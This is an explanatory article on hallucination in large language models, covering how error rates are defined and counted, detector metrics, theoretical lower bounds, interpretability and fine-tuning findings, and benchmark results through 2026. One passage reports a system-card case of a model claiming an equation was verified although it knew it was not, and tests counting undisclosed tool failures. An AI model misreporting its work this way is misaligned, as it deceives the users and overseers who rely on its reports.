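# Hallucination in large language models: how error rates have changed and how false answers are detected

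## What a hallucination is and how its rate is counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after being trained on enormous amounts of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical case. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

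Any figure for how often this happens depends on what one decides to count, and researchers have decided differently.

### How a language model answers

A model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model takes in the question and what it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

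Suppose each city name is a single token, and after the words "The capital of Australia is" a weak model assigns a probability of 60% to Canberra, 30% to Sydney and 10% to Melbourne. The program could pick the most likely token every time, but it often samples instead, meaning it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Over many sampled runs, this model would answer Canberra about six times in ten and Sydney about three times in ten. The user normally sees only one run, and a wrong answer is worded just like the right one.

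A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw spreads. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, so Canberra rises to 78% and Sydney drops to 20%. At T = 2 it takes their square roots, and Canberra falls to 47%. Close to zero, the most likely answer comes out nearly every time, which makes answers repeatable but not more accurate. If Sydney had started with the 60%, a temperature close to zero would have produced that wrong answer nearly every time.

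For an answer of several tokens, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.36. A long sentence therefore has a tiny probability even when the model's probabilities all favor one fact. That fact's probability is also split among many wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Any estimate of the model's confidence based on these probabilities has to account for both effects. No step in generating the text compares it with the world unless a developer connects the model to a search engine or gives it documents.

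### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has widened. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's use for language models to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. For general chatbots, which often have no source document, it came to mean false content about the world.

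Because of that history, two standards are in use. Faithfulness means agreement with a document the model was given, while factuality means agreement with real-world facts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates faithfulness with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful. If the article had the year wrong, a summary that repeated the year would be faithful but factually incorrect.

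The same answer can count as a hallucination under one standard but not another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every test state its source of truth, which parts of it the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim that nobody can check is labeled "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination.

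*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a conflict with the model's training data or with the text it is given, and treats factuality as a separate problem. A model whose training data stop in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Games in Paris that answer is false, but it matches the training data, so it does not count as a hallucination. Conversely, if a document puts the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction, which separates outdated knowledge from invention, two problems that need different fixes. But outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contain, so Bang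 and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A user who acts on a false answer is also no better off because it matched the training data, which is a reason to keep the broad definition.

Some critics object to the word "hallucination" because it credits a program with perceptions, and a few prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to truth. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grant that the metaphor needs care, but they keep it because its wide adoption reflects a real phenomenon.

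### Different errors that look alike

Their larger objection is that the word covers errors with different causes. They single out confabulations, which are false answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a question about a cancer drug, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times gave KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. Kalai's three dissertation titles also fit this pattern.

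A consistent error is a false answer that the model repeats each time, perhaps because its training text often repeated a misconception. In the Australian example, a model that assigns 95% probability to Sydney makes a consistent error. Whether an error is consistent determines which detectors can catch it. Semantic entropy, the detector that Farquhar and colleagues propose, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, so it would not flag a model that answers Sydney every time.

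Reasoning failures are also a separate kind of error. A model may have every fact it needs, such as a train's departure time and journey time, and still calculate the wrong arrival time by using the same faulty method on every run.

A model can also deceive deliberately, telling the user something that its own reasoning contradicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, working on an internal research draft, wrote that an equation had been computed and verified "even though it knew it had not", according to OpenAI's monitoring summary. OpenAI judges such cases from the model's written chain of reasoning, because the finished sentence looks like any other false statement. It also runs separate tests for deception. In one, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers gave models tasks that need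 a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to disclose this.

It is not always clear which false answers count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the model represents the world incorrectly, and exclude those where training has rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. But their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output, so a confident wrong guess meets it. OpenAI's simpler definition, "plausible but false statements", covers both kinds of error.

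### Why "the hallucination rate" has no single meaning

Even with a fixed definition, the hallucination rate depends on what the number of errors is divided by. Suppose two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right, gets 12 wrong and declines to answer 8. Model B gets 50 right, gets 2 wrong and declines to answer 48. Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is called abstention.

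| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all | 80% | 50% | How often does the user get the right answer? |
| Wrong-answer share | wrong ÷ all | 12% | 2% | How often does the user get a false answer? |
| Wrong among attempted | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 13% | 4% | When the model answers, how often is it wrong? |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all not correct | 60% | 4% | When the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? |
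| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all | 68 | 48 | What is left if each wrong answer cancels a right one? |

The last two formulas come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its grader can also mark an answer partially correct, and the hallucination rate counts these answers as "not correct". *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses much the same ratio.

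So model A "hallucinates" 12%, 13% or 60% of the time, depending on how the rate is counted. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts k, A scores 80 − 12k and B scores 50 − 2k, so A is better when k is below 3 and B is better when it is above 3. One would therefore choose A for a pub quiz, but B for drug doses, where a mistake does far more harm than three right answers do good.

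The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the easiest of these to misread. If model A improved to 90 right, 8 wrong and 2 declined, it would give more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but its rate would rise from 60% to 80%, because it gave a wrong answer to 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, so it does not indicate how many false statements a user will meet. A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

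Real test results show the same pattern. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had identical accuracy, 38.8%, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions attempted. On their short Wikipedia questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48% and GPT-4o 45%, but Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. That works out to a wrong answer on about 8% of all questions for Llama and about 43% for GPT-4o. The AA-Omniscience formula would give roughly 9% for Llama and 91% for GPT-4o.

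A hallucination rate also depends on whether it counts claims or responses. If each of a model's claims has an independent 2% chance of being false, a response with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 15 claims has a 26% chance. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, 12.7% of the o3 model's claims were wrong, while 22.0% of its responses had at least one major wrong claim. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because the newer model made more claims per response.

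Refusals also complicate how the rate is counted. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) deals with models that write code and name software packages that do not exist. It gives one rate per package named and another per piece of generated code. A refusal names no packages, so it lowers the second rate without changing the first. One model refused 31.5% of the time.

The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of models that name the wrong authors for academic papers, compares three formulas over 9,108 papers. All three ranked the papers almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). The choice of test questions can matter more. OpenAI's recent system cards measure errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and according to the GPT-6 Astra card, the resulting rates should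 be far higher than in ordinary use. These rates are good for comparing one model with the next, but not for estimating how often a typical user encounters errors.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and a user or program can hold back the risky ones. Model A's 92 attempted answers, 80 right and 12 wrong, will illustrate the usual measures.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. There are 80 × 12 = 960 such pairs here, so a detector that orders 768 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value is not evidence of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

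To act on the scores, someone has to pick a threshold. Say the detector flags 20 answers, of which 9 are wrong.

- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 9 of 20, or 45%.
- Recall is the share of errors that the detector catches: 9 of 12, or 75%.
- False alarms are right answers that it flags: 11 of 80, or 14%.

Rejection accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the flagged ones are removed. Model A got 80 of 92 answers right, or 87%. Without the 20 flagged answers, it got 69 of 72 right, or 96%. Farquhar and colleagues plot rejection accuracy for every possible cut-off and take the area under the curve, which they call AURAC. AURAC is close to what a user would gain in practice, but it depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. A detector that flags answers at random doesn't change accuracy, so on model A it would have an AURAC of about 0.87 and an AUROC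 of 0.5.

Precision also depends on how often the model being checked is wrong. Only 2 of model B's 52 answers were wrong. With the same recall and rate of false alarms, the same detector would on average catch 1.5 of those errors and flag about 7 right answers. Fewer than one flag in five would then be correct, although the detector's AUROC could still be 0.8.

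## Why models give confident false answers

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they use example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the base model into an assistant. Both stages can cause false answers, and pretraining would cause some even if every sentence in the training text were true.

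### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) traces these errors to arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

A training text might contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, with 800 about 100 famous people who appear eight times each and 200 about people who appear only once. A statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being about someone who doesn't appear in the other 999. By the same reasoning, roughly 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays the training text never gives. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

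A base model that imitates the text well will therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays are not in its training text. It has no information about these birthdays, so each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Out of 1,000 birthday statements, about 200 would concern these people, and on average more than 199 of those would be false. The model could avoid these errors by repeating only statements from its training text, but then it would give zero probability to a kind of statement that makes up a fifth of the birthday statements in real text.

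Kalai and Vempala call that mismatch miscalibration. They group statements by the probability the model gives them, then compare each group's total probability with its frequency in real text. The model that only repeats is off by 20 percentage points. This is calibration to text, which is not the same as the match between a model's confidence in an answer and its chance of being right. Their simplest bound is:

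hallucination rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 3q/f − √(6 ln(6/f) / n)

The once-only share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of training documents. The letter q is the ratio of true statements to false ones among all plausible statements of that kind, and f is the chance that the bound fails. The hallucination rate is at least 19.9% if the once-only share is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million false statements for every true one, n is 100 million and f is 1%.

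The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that every document is true, and that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world. Real text is messier, which would probably make errors more common. The proof also assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely, and these two assumptions limit the result more. Birthdays don't meet the first of the two, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term 3q/f is then 82% at f = 1%, and the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala can relax the assumption of equal likelihood, but one relaxed version also multiplies that term by n. *Innovation* (2026) calculates the training set size beyond which that version guarantees nothing.

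Kalai and Vempala doubt that larger training sets will eliminate facts that appear only once, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and developers deliberately remove duplicate documents. Their argument does not explain errors on facts that appear often. The title of a published article usually appears on many web pages, so invented references need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training data.

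The bound is difficult to test on a real chatbot. As Miao and Kearns point out in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), miscalibration depends on the true distribution of text, which researchers often cannot observe. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining which facts a base model will get wrong than for predicting a particular product's error rate.

### Why writing true statements is harder than checking them

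OpenAI's 2025 paper by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang extends the argument to errors of every kind. It relates writing to the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. If a base model wrote only valid statements, its probabilities could also be used to tell valid statements from errors. Where it is hard to tell them apart, the model must make errors.

To make this precise, take all plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Then use the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is:

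error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements that the classifier accepts and how often such statements occur in real text.

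To illustrate the proof, suppose the classifier accepts 10% of all possible errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them more than 10% of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up 30% of real text. If δ is zero, the model generates rejected statements 30% of the time too. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output within that 30%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors. Adding the 10% and the 30% gives twice the misclassification rate, since errors and valid statements each make up half of the test.

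For unseen birthdays, the bound is almost exact. A model with no information spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so every date falls just below the threshold and the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects every error but also rejects every valid statement, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

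A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If real text contains that answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 100% of the time, δ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the classifier accepts only "I don't know". The misclassification term is also 0.9, so subtracting δ brings the bound to zero or below.

A base model is unlikely to behave this way, because pretraining pushes δ down. Pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to real text. If δ were large, the model could improve its score by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together, and training tends to make such easy improvements. In tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated and post-training made it less so, which is consistent with this explanation.

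For arbitrary facts, the paper extends Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound to cover questions and abstentions, and gives a better bound for birthdays. With 100 million training examples, 364 wrong dates per person and a once-only share of 20%, a calibrated base model has an error rate of at least about 18%, with 99% confidence. The paper also describes a training procedure that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1%. In this idealized setting, the once-only share is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

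Some errors come from a poor model rather than from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. The same company's DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

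Base models also reproduce mistakes in their training text. Cleaning the text would help with those, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that it would not solve the problem, even if developers also added many examples of "I don't know". Their theorem already assumes error-free text and allows for many abstentions. Post-training reduces hallucination, but tests that give no credit for declining to answer still reward guessing.

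### How a familiar name can trigger a false answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to answer or decline a question. They represented the model's internal activity as features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts, and tracked how these features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced its output.

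In one test, researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model. Without the chat format, it behaved like a base model and continued the sentence with "Pickleball", though any sport would have been plausible. In the chat format, it apologized and declined to name a sport.

The tracing suggests that the model declines to answer by default. In any conversation between a user and the assistant, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

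To check that these features cause the behavior, the researchers changed them directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess, instead of declining to answer. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The same mechanism can fail even when researchers don't interfere with it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which held back the "can't answer" group even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed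 the "known answer" features, the model declined for Karpathy as well.

Familiarity with a name is a rough proxy for knowing a particular fact about that person. It probably fails most often for people who appear widely in the training text but whose papers, birthdays or addresses appear rarely. Once the model has started to answer, its general knowledge makes a false answer more convincing. For example, Karpathy works on deep learning, so a famous deep learning paper is a reasonable guess for one of his papers.

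This account is incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal strength to see an effect. They also chose cases where their method worked. But Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related mechanisms, including directions in a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that represent the text so far) that distinguish known from unknown entities. Shifting the hidden states along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones. They found the directions using only the base model, which suggests that post-training reuses a distinction the model had already learned.

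### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If those examples contain facts that are new to the model, it might learn to give answers that its knowledge does not support. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, and then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

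The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. While it had learned few of them, they did almost no harm, but as it learned more, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in a straight line. The researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. Accuracy falls to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. Training also reduced accuracy on facts the model had known very well, to 56% after prolonged training on unknown facts alone, compared with 96% when the researchers stopped training early. Stopping early or filtering out the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

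In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on well-known facts left out of the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at 96%.

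They then tested whether fine-tuning does this damage by teaching a general habit of answering without knowledge. If so, any unknown fact should do similar damage. They taught models which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Learning the same number about places with random codes lowered it by at most 4 points, although the models learned both sets completely.

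This suggests that similar names interfere with each other. The model stores related places in overlapping ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can push its answer for Milan toward Greece. In another test with 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's hidden states.

The remedy that worked best keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself while it learns. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also preserved the old knowledge, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts, so this method suits teaching a format or style. Both methods also worked on a realistic set of 15,000 instructions, where the model lost 7.4 points with ordinary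 fine-tuning, and 1.7 and 0.9 with the two remedies.

The 2024 finding has held up, but much of the harm now looks like forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the same training also makes a model more likely to guess about facts it never learned.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

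Some researchers conclude that hallucination can never be eliminated. For example, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states that zero hallucination cannot be guaranteed in general without extra assumptions.

One group of proofs concerns a trade-off between validity and breadth in languages, defined mathematically as sets of valid strings. According to OpenAI's summary of work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range. For example, the training examples 4, 8, 16 and 32 fit both "powers of 2" and "multiples of 4". A model that also produces 12 is wrong under the first rule, while a model that never produces 12 misses a valid number under the second.

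Other arguments are based on the limits of computation. For example, no practical program can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so no model without the key can reliably answer questions about the message's contents, however much text it was trained on.

A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. OpenAI describes a simple program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates if the database is correct. "I don't know" is also a valid response to the encrypted message. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn that their bound does not prove hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can lower the error rate by giving up calibration to text.

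These results are compatible. The lower bounds apply to models that match the distribution of their training text, even if that text contains abstentions. To avoid them, a model has to abstain more often than abstentions occur in its training text. The breadth proofs likewise don't rule out a model that gives up part of the valid range. Neither result requires a model to misstate its confidence. A model could decline most questions about obscure birthdays and be right nine times in ten when it is 90% confident, yet be badly calibrated to its training text.

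The database program is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but it handles only questions its designers foresaw. It does not show how a model that takes questions on any subject could tell which ones to decline, and a model got that wrong in the Karpathy answer. Declining also leaves the user without an answer. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer a model could find, whatever its size or search tools.

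## Error rates on factual questions asked without sources

Factual questions asked without attached documents or a search engine are the most direct test of what a model learned in training. The score depends on how much the model learned and on how it responds when it hasn't learned the answer. Scores have improved a great deal since 2024, though not steadily, and developers have improved them in different ways.

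### The early record: SimpleQA and PersonQA

In October 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that is easy to check. OpenAI picked questions that were hard for the models of the time. GPT-4o, then its main model, got 38% right and 61% wrong, and declined only 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right (29%) but also fewer wrong (36%), because it declined more than a third of the questions. In February 2025 OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 got about 63% right and 37% wrong, and still almost never declined.

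Two months later the trend seemed to reverse. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer, reported their hallucination rates on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions on public facts about people. The rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1.

OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. The card's accuracy figures are consistent with this, since o3 got 59% right and o1 got 47%. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's lower accuracy, 36%, to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge.

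OpenAI's explanation is correct but incomplete, and it makes the change sound more neutral than it was. Each model's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to less than 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all questions. If so, o1 left 37% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, and o3 left only 8%. Of the 29 percentage points that o3 gained in attempts, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong ones. Overall, o3 gave twice as many false answers as o1. OpenAI did not explain why o3 attempted questions that it was more likely to get wrong than right, and said that more research was needed.

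### How AA-Omniscience works

SimpleQA and PersonQA report right and wrong answers separately. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, combines them into a single score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones.

Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains because together they account for 44% of US wages and because people who work in them increasingly use language models. A typical question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. Few people other than specialists would know the answer, Faulkner County.

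An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, many cases fit a draft question about which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, so the agent narrowed it to a case that the Privy Council decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited, because the answer is a fact about a web page rather than about programming.

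The team also tested each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult, so error rates on AA-Omniscience are much higher than a user would see on everyday questions. Outdated training data explains little of the difficulty, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information that first became public in 2025.

Models take the test without tools. They are told to give just the answer, and that it is better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong. Every wrong answer therefore comes from a model that had been explicitly allowed to decline.

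A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the original test. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other candidates. It grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader marks 24.8 correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect. An answer that expresses uncertainty and gives no value counts as not attempted. The same grade applies when a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but mentions two philosophers who might have.

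The grader can be strict. If a question asks for a three-part version number and the reference answer is 1.5.0, the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect. The error totals therefore include some near misses that few people would call hallucinations.

A partial answer or an abstention adds nothing to the net score. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so the best strategy for a high net score is to answer whenever p is above one half. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the threshold to one third. Many uses call for a larger penalty instead. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist, for example, loses more than she gains from one correct citation.

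The test is also limited because all its original questions are in English and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their phrasing may suit OpenAI's models.

### November 2025: the best scores were barely above zero

Only three of the 36 models in the first round had a positive net score. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

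The models with the most correct answers did not have the highest net scores. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (set to reason at length) each got 39% of the questions right, more than any other model. But GPT-5 had an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it didn't get right. It therefore answered about 49% of the test wrongly and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right, 36%, but answered only about 31% wrongly.

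Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%. But it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so a user would still have seen more false answers than true ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such models in systems that can pass a question to a search tool, because a model's admission that it doesn't know the answer can trigger a search.

Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, larger ones generally got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, two large Chinese models, were the most accurate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller than the Kimi K2 models and more than a year old, had a better net score than both because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, also beat some larger models.

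General ability was an equally poor predictor of results on this test. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored well on Artificial Analysis's overall index of reasoning, coding and other skills, but did badly on this test because they guessed so often. The ranking also changed with the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science.

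### December 2026: more knowledge in one model, fewer guesses in another

A little over a year later, the top of the table has changed completely. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67.

The difference between those two numbers, 79 − 67 = 12%, is the share of all questions the model answered wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate, the share of those failures that were wrong answers, is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

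| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | original | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | original | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

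The wrong-answer shares in the table, and some of the other entries, follow from the published figures by the same arithmetic.

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did, mainly because it answers more questions correctly. But its hallucination rate is higher than the older model's. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it answers more than half wrongly instead of declining. Longer reasoning does little to change this. Two lower reasoning settings of the same model answer 78% and 77% of questions correctly, with net scores (percent correct minus percent wrong) of 65 and 64, so both answer about 13% wrongly.

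Google's flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and its Gemini 4 Argon each have a hallucination rate of 4%. In November 2025, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which puts it at roughly 80% or higher. Google's models used to guess almost always and now almost never do. This change has more to do with how a developer trains a model to decline to answer than with how much the model knows.

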